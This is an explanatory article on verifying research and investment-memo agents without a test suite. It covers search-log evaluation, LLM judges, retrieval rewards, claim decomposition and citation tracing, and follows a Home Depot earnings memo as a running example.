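# Checking the Work of Research and Investment-Analysis Agents When There Is No Test Suite

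## Why a research report cannot be tested like a program

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources and writes an answer or report over many steps. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, describes the work as breaking a complex query into parts, searching repeatedly for varied sources, and combining the evidence into a structured report with citations. Anyone relying on such a report first has to check whether it is right. A verifier is a program, model or person that does this checking by accepting, rejecting or scoring the agent's output or one of its steps.

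Programmers have long been able to check code with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. A report contains nothing to run, and it goes through many steps before a reader sees it. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one design. A lead agent analyses the user's query, saves a plan and creates subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent evaluates its results, refines its next query and returns its findings. When the lead agent decides it has enough, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the draft to attach sources to claims. A subagent can miss a page or misread one, the lead agent can condense a finding badly, and the citation agent can attach the wrong passage. In the finished text, all of these mistakes look like ordinary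 sentences.

Investment analysis is one field where agents now do this work from start to finish. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 memos on 30 public companies. Each memo had seven required sections, 900 to 1,200 words and a short table of metrics. Each agent worked from a fixed bundle of official documents, which consisted of the company's quarterly or annual filing, its earnings release and sometimes a presentation or transcript. In one memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, OpenAI's Codex wrote in three sections that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, but the earnings release in the agent's bundle reported a rise of 0.8%. Investors in retailers watch this figure closely because it leaves out the effect of newly opened stores.

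That memo can serve as a running example, with web sources added. Luo and colleagues barred their agents from searching the web, but an agent in ordinary use would probably use news articles and competitors' web pages as well as the filings. In the example, an investor receives the memo and wants to know how far to trust it.

### What a test suite provides

In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for fixing software bugs, a coding agent receives a reported issue from a Python project and edits the code. A program then runs the project's tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that the fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and nothing that worked before has broken. The result comes from running the code, so nobody has to interpret it. Anyone can repeat the run with a little computing time and should get the same answer. The result is also independent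 of the agent, provided that somebody else wrote the tests.

The Home Depot memo has these properties only to a small degree. A program can recompute a growth rate from two figures in the filings, which comes close to execution, but no program can execute the claim that high interest rates held back kitchen renovations. Checks are also hard to repeat, because a web page may change after the agent has cited it, and a language model may grade the same memo differently the second time. Checking by hand is slow. The memos that Luo and colleagues collected contain on average between 48 and 63 checkable statements, depending on the agent. If a person needs three minutes to find and read the passage behind each statement (an assumption, and an optimistic one for a long filing), a memo with 50 statements takes two and a half hours to check.

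Independence is the property people overlook most easily. An agent with web access selects its own evidence, so a checker who opens only the cited pages sees only what the agent selected and cannot tell whether it missed an important page.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks the checks available in different fields on eight levels, according to whether passing a check guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. Formal proof checkers rank first, executable tests second, tracing statements to their sources fourth, human expert judgment sixth, and a model's own opinion last. Expert judgment ranks below source tracing because the ranking measures resistance to influence, and a fluent report can mislead an expert.

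The drop from the second step of the ladder to the fourth matters most for the memo. A passed test shows that the program behaves correctly on that input, but a correct citation shows only where a statement came from, and the conclusion drawn from it may still be false. Ding and colleagues give the medical example of an agent that can point to a genuine opacity on a chest X-ray and still reach the wrong diagnosis. They also stress that the ladder grades individual claims, not whole systems, because a well-checked claim tends to make an unchecked one beside it seem more credible. In the memo, a table of correctly copied revenue figures has this effect on the growth thesis below it.

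Tests can still be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI had screened the 731 public tasks with an automated filter, which flagged 286 for closer review. AI investigators supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. Some tests rejected working code because they required implementation details that the task description never mentioned. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

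Programs and reports differ only in degree. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and they observe that for many systems the tester has none and must inspect the outputs by hand. But once an engineer fixes a faulty test, the fix applies to every later submission, while next quarter's memo on Home Depot needs a fresh check of nearly every line.

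### Anthropic's account of the difficulty

In its January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic gives four reasons why research agents are hard to evaluate. First, what counts as comprehensive, well sourced or even correct depends on whether the task is a market scan, due diligence for an acquisition or a scientific report. For example, a memo on Home Depot probably has to cover the company's lease obligations if it is for a lender, but can skip them if it is a first look. Second, experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is complete (and they also make mistakes). Third, reference content keeps changing, so an answer that was right in February can be wrong after the company revises its guidance. Fourth, longer, more open-ended outputs leave more room for error.

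*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of automated graders for research agents, adds that the research process has no standard form either. Two agents can reach equally good memos through different searches, so a checker cannot just compare an agent's steps with a reference sequence. The market's feedback on an investment memo is late and noisy.

Anthropic proposes combining several kinds of check. When a question has one correct answer, such as a company's third-quarter revenue, a program can compare the agent's answer with the known one. For other questions, Anthropic proposes checking groundedness, coverage and source quality.

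A groundedness check works on claims, which are single checkable statements taken from a report with the context needed to understand them. "Sales rose 0.8%" needs the company, the quarter and the word "comparable" to count as a claim. A source supports a claim if a reader of the source would agree that it establishes the claim, including any qualifiers. Home Depot's earnings release supports the claim that comparable sales rose 0.8% in the quarter, but that figure alone would not support the claim that they rose because consumers felt more confident.

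Groundedness is agreement between a report and its sources, which is different from truth. Luo and colleagues make this distinction for their own labels, which record whether a claim matches the selected disclosures. An agent that copies a misprint from a press release has made a grounded but false claim. If it adds a correct fact from its training data that none of its sources support, that claim is true but ungrounded.

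A coverage check, as Anthropic uses the term, compares an answer with a list of key facts that a good answer must include. (In work on verifiers, "coverage" can also mean the share of cases on which a verifier gives a verdict.) If comparable sales growth were on the list, the check would catch the Home Depot error directly. The error is harder to catch with a groundedness check, because no single passage supports a statement that something was not disclosed, and the checker must search the whole bundle to refute it.

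Source-quality checks assess whether the agent consulted authoritative sources or merely the ones it retrieved first. Human testers of Anthropic's research system noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms (sites written to rank well in search engines) over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. A report based on such sources could be poor even if every claim in it matched its source.

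An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, does much of this checking. It usually scores the report item by item against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For its research system, Anthropic used five criteria: factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. It tried several specialised judges, then found that a single call with a single prompt gave the most consistent scores and the closest match to human judgment. One of the four criteria in *DRACO* is presentation quality, which is not on Anthropic's list. Someone has to define a good report before a judge can score one, and developers' definitions differ. Anthropic therefore advises calibrating the judge against experts frequently. It reports that its judge was especially effective on test questions with a clear answer, such as which pharmaceutical companies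 have the three largest research budgets.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Questions of that kind are much easier to verify than to solve, which is not true of the memo. Jason Wei (2025), an AI researcher, calls this property asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to fill in but only moments to check. Wei's examples include BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of 1,266 questions for testing how well agents find obscure information on the web.

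An agent may have to go through tens or even hundreds of websites to answer one BrowseComp question, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the human question writers aimed for questions that were hard to solve but had easily verified answers, and confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research failed on them. The answers are short, and a checker who has a candidate answer can search directly for whether it meets each condition in the question. The hard part is finding the answer. In Anthropic's analysis of performance on BrowseComp, the amount of text that the agents processed explained 80% of the variance by itself.

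An open-ended memo can be harder to check than to write. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, while testing its benefits takes years. Similarly, an agent can write in seconds that Home Depot's sales will recover once mortgage rates fall. There is no short answer to check this claim against, and the evidence is scattered, with some of it not yet available.

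Wei suggests doing some of the research beforehand as a partial remedy. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for a coding exercise. Sometimes the preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles many answers, but the rest must still be looked up. The memo resembles the footballer case. Before checking any claims, Luo and colleagues built a store of facts from each company's official documents so that a program could match current figures against it. This makes the memo's current figures almost as easy to check as BrowseComp answers, but its explanations and forecasts are no easier to check than before.

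Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be verified, and he expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. BrowseComp fits this pattern, since a score of 78.4% ranks only fifteenth on Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, although the leaderboard relies on developers' own reports and so may be unreliable. If Wei is right, agents will probably improve faster at the easily checked figures and quotations in a memo than at its reasoning, and accurate figures will become a worse guide to whether the argument is sound.

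Cunningham (2025) is more hopeful in *LLM verification*, predicting that documents of all kinds will come with a checklist that language models have verified, much as programmers now rely on unit tests and mathematicians on the proof checker Lean. His sample checklist covers factual accuracy, logical consistency, the novelty of the central idea and readability. The analogy overrates the checklist, because Lean and unit tests execute something, whereas a tick beside "central idea is novel" is a model's opinion, the lowest step on the ladder of Ding and colleagues. Such a tick could still be useful, but a reader would need to know how often it is wrong.

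### How to measure a verifier

Barr and colleagues compare the verifier one actually has, D, with an imaginary oracle, G, that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). They also allow D to be undefined for some inputs. The equivalent for a report checker is to abstain, which it should do when the evidence doesn't settle whether to accept or reject.

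Real verifiers of reports are neither sound nor complete, so researchers measure how close they come with precision and recall. Precision is the share of items the verifier assigns to a class that belong in it. Recall is the share of items belonging in the class that the verifier assigns to it. Perfect precision on accepted claims corresponds to soundness, and perfect recall corresponds to completeness.

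A verifier's precision and recall depend greatly on whether they are measured on correct claims or wrong ones. In a memo with 50 claims, 5 of them wrong, a verifier that accepts everything scores 90% precision and 100% recall on correct claims without checking any of them, but its recall on wrong claims is zero. A second verifier flags four claims, three of which are wrong, so its precision on errors is 75% and its recall is 60%. The false alarm takes the investor a few minutes to check, while the two errors it missed stay in the memo.

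Whoever checks the Home Depot memo therefore has to answer several questions. Did the agent search in the right places, and for long enough? What does the memo claim, and where did each claim come from? Does the source support the claim as worded? Do the figures refer to the same quarter, unit and definition as the filing? Does the investment view follow from the facts? How often is the checker itself wrong? How should someone combine fifty separate verdicts into one decision to accept or reject the whole memo? Could some of these checks run while the agent is still writing, early enough to change the result?

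## Checking the search: whether queries were well formed and enough was looked for

The Home Depot memo depends on what its agent found, so a checker can start with the agent's search log, which lists the queries sent, the results returned and the pages opened. For each query, the checker can ask whether it is intelligible, whether it describes the information the task needs, and whether it would retrieve that information from the agent's index, the collection of documents its search tool looks through.

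Faruqui and Das (2018), in *Identifying Well-formed Natural Language Questions*, gave an early definition that covers only intelligibility. A query is a well-formed question if it is grammatical, correctly spelled and explicitly asks a question. The two Google researchers wanted to identify queries that ordinary language software could interpret reliably. They had five crowdworkers label each of 25,100 queries from the question site WikiAnswers, and the workers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The best classifier reached 70.7% accuracy on the test queries, against 61.5% for calling every query badly formed and about 88% for one of the researchers labelling by hand. *A Syntax Aware BERT for Identifying Well-Formed Queries in a Curriculum Framework* (2022) adds that a query should make sense, but its classifier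 still relies heavily on grammar.

Under this definition, "what causes headaches during evenings" passes and "headache evenings?" fails, although a search engine may well return similar pages for both. Research agents often write queries that fail. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) recorded an agent searching for "Microsoft Alphabet credit rating AAA Moody's S&P 2025", which is not a question, and then citing a page that reported Microsoft's ratings. *SAGE* (2026), a retrieval benchmark for research agents, found that commercial agents tend to write structured phrases, while the open-source agent DR Tulu strings keywords together. DR Tulu still beat the Gemini 2.5 agents on short-answer questions.

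### Why a query has no correct answer

The same query can succeed on one index and fail on another. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) sent identical questions to several search tools over the same 100,195 web documents. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, placed on average 1.2% of the relevant documents in its first five results. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that compares texts by meaning, placed 14.5% there. With a larger collection of about 9.8 million documents, BM25's figure rose to 2.2% and the neural model's fell to 11.6%. BM25 probably improved because a larger collection gives a more accurate measure of which words are rare. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) lets an agent search the same documents with terminal tools instead of an index. With those tools, an exact phrase is likely to work better than a full question.

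Suppose the agent needs Home Depot's comparable sales growth for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024. The last column below gives reasonable expectations, not test results.

| Query | Well-formed question? | Asks for the right figure? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did Home Depot's sales grow in the fourth quarter of 2024? | Yes | No. Total sales include new stores, and the year could be calendar or fiscal | A true growth rate for the wrong measure |
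| By how much did Home Depot's comparable sales change in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024? | Yes | Yes | Good where the tool searches by meaning |
| home depot fourth quarter fiscal 2024 comparable sales | No | Yes | The earnings release, on most indexes |
| HD comps Q4 FY24 | No | Yes | Analysts' notes, but little from a keyword index of filings, which spell these terms out |
| comparable sales | No | Only inside the right document | The exact line if the agent has opened the release, and almost anything on the open web |

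The value of a query also depends on what the agent already has and what it does next. Once the agent has read the release, the third query in the table adds nothing, and a search for the same quarter a year earlier would be more useful. A query for the date fiscal 2024 ended returns no sales figure, but it may help the agent choose the right release next. A checker who looked only at its results would mark it down.

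Scoring a search by the final answer can reward bad searches and penalize good ones. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, point out that an agent can search badly and still answer correctly from memory, or make a necessary search and then get the answer wrong.

### Measuring a search against known evidence

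If someone has already identified the relevant documents, a program can count how many of them the agent found. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to make this possible. They gave OpenAI's o3 model questions from BrowseComp together with their answers and had it collect web pages supporting each part. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and marking the passages that justified each clue. The result is 830 questions with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, in a fixed collection that also contains plausible distractors. The score for a run is its recall over all its searches:

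recall = (evidence documents the agent retrieved) / (all evidence documents for the question)

GPT-5 with BM25 retrieved 61.7% of the evidence and answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. With the neural search tool, it retrieved 79.0% and got 70.1% right, using slightly fewer searches. An older model, GPT-4.1, got 14.6% right with BM25 but 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the evidence, so most of its failures on these questions came from searching rather than reading.

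Recall is measured over a whole run, so it does not show which query was at fault. It also counts a document as found once the tool returns it, even if the agent never sees the relevant passage. In the main experiments, the agents saw only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each result. For 13.5% of the questions, this cut removed the answer from every document that contained it. Allowing GPT-4.1 to open whole documents raised its accuracy with the neural tool from 35.4% to 43.6%. The Home Depot error may have happened this way, since the release was in the agent's bundle. Nobody can label the whole web, so a useful page without a label counts as irrelevant. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on a version with 553 million documents, which is closer to real conditions, but that version keeps only questions for which the collection supports every reasoning step.

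Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, score each round of searching separately. They use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For each of n known relevant documents, let cᵢ be its highest similarity to any document returned in this round, and mᵢ its highest similarity to anything returned in earlier rounds. Similarity here is overlap in wording, with rare words counting for more. If the tool returns k documents, then

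gain G = (1/n) Σ max(cᵢ − mᵢ, 0)

redundancy P = (returned documents already seen in earlier rounds) / k

reward = G − P

For example, suppose the two relevant documents are Home Depot's release for the quarter and its release for the same quarter a year earlier. The first search returns three new documents whose best similarities to the two releases are 0.9 and 0.2, so the reward is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. A reworded search returns the same three documents, so its reward is −1. A third search finds the earlier release, which raises the best similarity for that release from 0.2 to 0.9, but also returns one document already seen. Its gain is (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35 and its redundancy is 1/3, so the reward is only about 0.02, even though the search found a relevant document that the first two had missed.

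In training, the formula helped more than that example suggests. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, a 7-billion-parameter model matched the reference answer exactly 38.5% of the time, compared with 28.2% when trained the same way without the step rewards. On HotpotQA, a similar set, the score rose only from 37.4% to 38.0%. Search-R1, an earlier system rewarded only for its final answer, scored 43.2% there, but it had trained on HotpotQA questions. The redundancy penalty did not help by itself, but removing it from the full method cut the 2WikiMultiHopQA score to 30.0%. *Erase to Improve* (2025) later used the same gain-minus-redundancy formula.

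Wang and colleagues also rewarded queries for sharing words with reference queries derived with GPT-4o. Without this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on two of the four test sets and worse on the other two. This result is unsurprising if differently worded queries can work equally well.

*IG-Search* (2026) needs no labelled documents, only the correct answer a*. It compares how probable the model finds that answer after reading the real search results and after reading random documents in their place:

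information gain = log p(a* | real results) − log p(a* | random documents)

A positive value means the search made the right answer more likely. This measure handles differences in wording better than counting shared terms, but the checker must already know what the agent was supposed to find out.

### Judges and critics that score single queries

An LLM judge can score a query without reference documents. In SLATE, a training method that Samarinas, Chang and Zamani (2026), in *Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, describe, the model being trained proposes five possible next steps from the same point in a run. A judge gives each proposed query −1, 0 or +1 after considering its relevance, specificity, searchability, alignment and novelty. It scores the reasoning behind the query on the same scale, and the reward for a search step is the sum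 of the two:

r = r(reasoning) + r(query)

Because the five candidates share everything that came before, any difference in their rewards comes from that one step. Samarinas and colleagues prove that comparing candidates this way can reduce the variance of the training signal by a factor of up to T in a run of T steps. Their proof of the full reduction assumes that the steps' rewards are independent given what came before. That is a strong assumption for search, because one good query often makes the next one easier.

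SLATE's criteria cover relevance to the task and fit with the index, which Faruqui and Das's definition leaves out. But in the procedure as described, the judge scores the candidates before the search engine runs the chosen one, so its searchability score is an estimate made without consulting the index. These estimates still seem useful. Averaged over seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way matched 46.1% of answers exactly, against 43.1% for Search-R1, and a 3-billion-parameter model reached 39.6% against 30.3%. These gains come from the whole method, which also scores the final answer against a known one, so they do not show how accurate the query scores are.

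*SRR-Judge* (2026) trains a dedicated judge whose criteria include whether a query reflects its intended goal and uses suitable keywords. The training labels are majority votes over five runs of another language model. *EG-GRPO* (2026) offers a rare comparison with human judgement. It uses a judge to mark when an agent acquired each piece of evidence, and human annotators reviewed 67 evidence claims from ten runs. The judge was right 91% of the time about whether the retrieved text supported a claim, and 94% of the time about which citation first did so. Ten runs is a small sample, and recognising evidence after it has been retrieved is easier than predicting whether a query will retrieve it.

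Xiong and colleagues train a critic, a process reward model that scores each intermediate step instead of the final result. Their framework, RAG-Gym, describes a search as a series of states and actions. A state is the question, the reasoning so far and the documents retrieved, and an action is either another query or a final answer. At each step the agent proposes several actions, the critic scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. The researchers used these scores to guide agents, but the scores could also help someone review a finished log.

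A critic trained on runs of Llama-3.1-8B also raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on medical exam questions, from 76.8% to 78.1%. This small gain suggests that some qualities of a good query don't depend on which agent wrote it. Xiong and colleagues also found that agents rewarded only for final answers often retrieved few of the relevant documents even when they answered correctly, probably because they relied on memory. Their own agent drafts an answer, looks for a claim that the retrieved documents don't support, and writes its next query to find the missing evidence. A reviewer could similarly check the memo's log to see whether the agent ever searched for support for each unsupported statement.

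Query performance prediction, an older technique from search engine research, estimates how well a query will retrieve when nobody has labelled the results. It suits agents because they make up their queries as they go, so human relevance labels never exist in advance. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) applies it to the queries that two search agents generate and examines whether the estimates change over a run and correlate with answer quality. But a high estimate is only weak evidence that the query was the right one to ask, and the first query in the table above might score very well.

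### From short answers to an open memo

The gains above all come from questions with short, known answers, and they may not carry over even to harder questions of that type. *CAFE* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with feedback on its search runs and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus. The agent matched 7.7% of answers exactly, compared with 4.4% for the untrained model and 6.8% after more conventional reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 answered 10.4% of the questions correctly with the neural search tool, the same as Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. Both made fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5 made more than twenty. Search-R1 has no step rewards, so this result isn't direct evidence against them, but StepSearch and SLATE also train on questions that need only a few searches.

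The memo has no correct answer to check against, not even a short one, so information gain can't be computed. Recall and the StepSearch gain can't be computed either without labelled documents. The redundancy penalty, the judge's query score, the trained critic and the performance predictor can still be applied to a finished log, because none of them needs an answer key at that stage. However, the evidence for them comes from quiz-like questions. Even together, they could show that the agent avoided repeating itself and wrote sensible queries when it had never searched for an important subject.

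A partial solution is to list the evidence a good memo should rest on. For a quarterly memo on Home Depot, the list might contain the earnings release, the filing, the same quarter's release from a year earlier and the latest results from Lowe's, its main competitor. A program can then compute recall against the list. This would catch an agent that never opened the release, but the score doesn't include valuable pages that nobody expected, and finding those is one reason to use a research agent.

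The right list also depends on what the investor cares about. Sharma and Suchdev had two agents, one using an OpenAI model and one an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. One version of the prompt emphasized long-term growth, another emphasized long-term resilience, and a third stated no priority. Each agent ran each version six times, producing 36 reports and 450 search queries. The researchers compared runs by the share of search words they had in common, then shuffled the labels on the runs to see how often chance would produce as large a difference.

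The Anthropic agent's runs shared 41% of their search words on average when the prompt was the same and 33% when it differed, a gap that remained significant after correction for the study's 46 tests. The OpenAI agent's runs shared 43% in both cases. Neither agent's sources differed detectably by priority. But 21 of the 24 reports with a stated priority focused on it, so an agent can write a differently focused report from much the same material. Six of the growth reports ranked the companies. The four from OpenAI's agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and preferred Microsoft, while the two from Anthropic's agent judged growth by its pace and preferred Alphabet. The study covers one task on one day, and six runs per prompt could easily be too few to detect smaller differences.

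So the prompt does not fully specify what the task needs. Searches for credit ratings are relevant if resilience means the ability to repay debt, but less so if the investor wants to know how sales would hold up in a recession. A list of expected web pages would also be unreliable, because an agent's sources can vary widely between reports. The OpenAI agent made 94% of its citations to the same nine documents, but pairs of the Anthropic agent's reports shared on average only 5% of their sources. It is probably better to list key facts, as in Anthropic's coverage check, and accept any reliable page that contains them.

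### When to stop, and how to check that something is absent

Most training methods treat stopping as a matter of efficiency. SLATE adds a bonus of λ(B − t)/B when the agent answers at step t of a budget of B steps. With the published settings, λ = 0.1 and B = 4, answering at the first step earns 0.075 and answering at the last earns nothing. *PiCA* (2026) subtracts a penalty that starts at the third search and can grow exponentially with each further step. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) instead uses a judge to label every tool call. Its reward penalises redundant calls even in correct runs and credits genuine exploration in runs that end in a wrong answer.

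A preference for short searches may suit questions that need two or three facts, but it could work badly on longer tasks. In Chen and colleagues' tests with the neural search tool, raising the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-20B increased its searches from about 2 to 24 per question and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. The extra reasoning may account for part of the accuracy gain.

Other methods directly train the agent's decision to stop searching. *s3* (2025) rewards the whole search, including the stop decision, by how much the answer improves on plain one-shot retrieval. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) has the agent end each training run by judging whether its search is complete. A judgment of "incomplete" triggers a revision, and the reward depends on whether the revision makes the answer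 right or wrong. The method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 24.3% across ten benchmarks. Both methods use a known answer to determine whether the agent stopped too soon, but an investor checking a memo has no known answer to use.

When the agent stops searching matters most if it reports that something does not exist, as Codex did with Home Depot's comparable sales growth. If the agent worked from a fixed bundle of documents, a checker can test the claim thoroughly by searching the full text of every document, including tables and footnotes, for each name the figure goes by ("comparable sales", "same-store sales", "comps"). Someone then reads the near matches. If nothing turns up, the checker can accept "not found in these documents". The agent's log also matters, because an agent that saw only search snippets has little basis for saying that a document omits something. Sharma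 and Suchdev's Anthropic agent, for example, wrote all 18 of its reports without opening a page.

Nobody can read the whole open web, so a failed search is weaker evidence that something doesn't exist than it appears. When the students checking BrowseComp-Plus found o3's evidence inadequate, they had to search for at least 20 minutes before concluding that they could not collect suitable documents. They had the correct answers, and the question writers had presumably seen the evidence, but 175 of the 1,005 questions still failed the check, most commonly because the students could not find enough support.

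A little probability shows how much an empty search should count. Let p be the probability, before searching, that the figure is public, and r the probability that the search would find it if it were. After a search that finds nothing,

P(public | not found) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Large retailers normally report comparable sales, so p, the probability before searching that the figure is public, might be 0.95. If r, the probability that the search finds a public figure, is 0.8, there is still a 79% chance that the figure is public after an empty search, so it makes sense to keep looking. For a figure that companies rarely publish, with p at 0.2, the same empty search lowers the probability to about 5%. These inputs are assumptions, but an investor could estimate r by asking the agent to find similar figures that are known to be public and counting how many it finds. Repeating a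 failed search in nearly the same words hardly raises r, because the same index will tend to miss the same page. A different tool or a visit to the company's investor relations site is more likely to help.

A verifier that finds nothing on the web should therefore accept "the agent did not find this figure" if the log supports it, and abstain on "the company does not disclose this figure". It need not abstain if the company has announced that it stopped reporting the figure, because the announcement can be cited and a reader can check it.

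## Splitting a report into claims and tracing each to its source

The search log shows which pages the agent retrieved. The next step is to check whether the memo's statements come from those pages. A checker picks out the checkable sentences, adds any missing context, decides whether to split each sentence, identifies which citations belong to each claim, opens the cited pages and records the result.

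This invented passage comes from a second version of the Home Depot memo, in which the agent has found the comparable sales figure: "Comparable sales in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024 are the clearest sign of a recovery. They rose 0.8%, faster than at Lowe's, although high interest rates held back kitchen renovations." The second sentence ends with citations to Home Depot's earnings release, Lowe's earnings release and a news article.

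The opening sentence is mostly a judgement, so no source can confirm or refute it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors in multi-agent research systems, uses a language model to filter out sentences that need no citation, including introductions, transitions, summaries and inferences from earlier statements. Inferences are often the reason people read an investment memo, so a checker should set them aside for separate review instead of dropping them.

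The second sentence is checkable, but "they" means nothing outside the passage. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible, verifiable, faithful to the original and understandable without the surrounding text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds that the claims taken from a sentence should together cover all its verifiable facts, and that none should introduce anything new. Applied to the example, with invented results, this gives:

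| Claim with context restored | What the checker finds | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Home Depot's comparable sales rose 0.8% in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024 | Home Depot's release contains the figure | Supported |
| Home Depot's comparable sales grew faster than Lowe's in the same quarter | The link to Lowe's release returns an error | Not checked |
| High interest rates held back kitchen renovations in that quarter | The article discusses interest rates and house sales, but not kitchens | Not supported by this page |

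The investor has nothing more to check in the first row. The second requires a working copy of Lowe's release, and for the third the investor has to find better evidence or remove the claim. If Lowe's release showed faster growth than Home Depot's, the second row would change to "contradicted" and the memo would need correcting.

### Atomic facts or whole sentences

The practice of splitting sentences this finely owes much to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They wanted to compare language models on long answers, which usually mix true and false statements. In their data, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. A "partly supported" label would have been subjective, and rejecting every mixed sentence would have given a nearly correct answer the same score as a mostly false one. They therefore broke each answer into atomic facts, short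 statements containing one piece of information each, and computed

FActScore of an answer = (atomic facts the knowledge source supports) / (all atomic facts in the answer)

A model's score is the average over the questions it answers. Min and colleagues had models write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity's search-based system 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Facts were also less reliable near the end of a biography than near the beginning, so a checker who reads only the first page of a memo may overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

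FActScore depends on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Investment memos don't, because their sources can conflict and an error in comparable sales matters far more than one in the year the company was founded. FActScore also measures only precision, so an agent can raise its score by writing less or by adding trivial facts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that trivial subclaims inflate precision.

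Splitting a report into claims may make checking more accurate. *CREDENCE* (2026) says two earlier systems, ProgramFC and SAFE, showed that splitting improves fact-checking, but it also says that breaking claims up too finely can do harm. Weaker checkers seem to benefit most, because simpler claims are easier for them to judge.

*MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent benefit from splitting claims into atomic facts. It divided each claim into two to four facts and accepted the claim only if the document supported all of them. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, and specialised fact-checking models had mixed results. Splitting also multiplied the time and cost of checking by two to four, so the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy. GPT-4 is an old model, but if stronger checkers gain less from splitting, the advice is probably better now.

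A checker's errors also add up when every part must pass. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, and its mistakes are independent. It will then reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of fully supported sentences that contain four facts. Splitting can also lose meaning. The word "although" in the Home Depot sentence implies that interest rates worked against the company's sales, but none of the three claims in the table includes this. If the word were "because", the loss would be worse, since a checker could confirm both halves of the sentence without testing the causal link.

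When checking whole sentences, a judge may accept one because most of it fits the source. The prompt that Hirsch and colleagues use to test support allows this by defining "fully supported" as most of the information having support. Even so, the sentence is usually the better starting unit for a memo. An investor needs to know which sentences to fix, and one with a single false part needs fixing, so checking a memo doesn't require the partial credit that Min and colleagues needed to compare models. A reasonable compromise is to check whole sentences first, then split those that fail or that draw on several sources.

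### Attaching citations and opening the pages

Agents often place one citation at the end of several sentences, so the checker has to decide which of those sentences it covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a PwC study, does this with a parser, a program that analyses the structure of a text. The parser reads reports in Markdown, a plain-text format for headings and links, and recognises numbered references, footnotes and inline links. It divides the text into sentences and applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Because the parser uses no language model, the same report always produces the same pairs of sentences and citations.

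The rule is convenient but crude. In the example, it would attach all three citations to the opening sentence about a recovery, even though that sentence is the agent's own opinion. Hirsch and colleagues instead use a language model to decide which citations belong to each sentence, including citations elsewhere in the section or in an earlier section. This should handle such cases better, but the model can also make mistakes.

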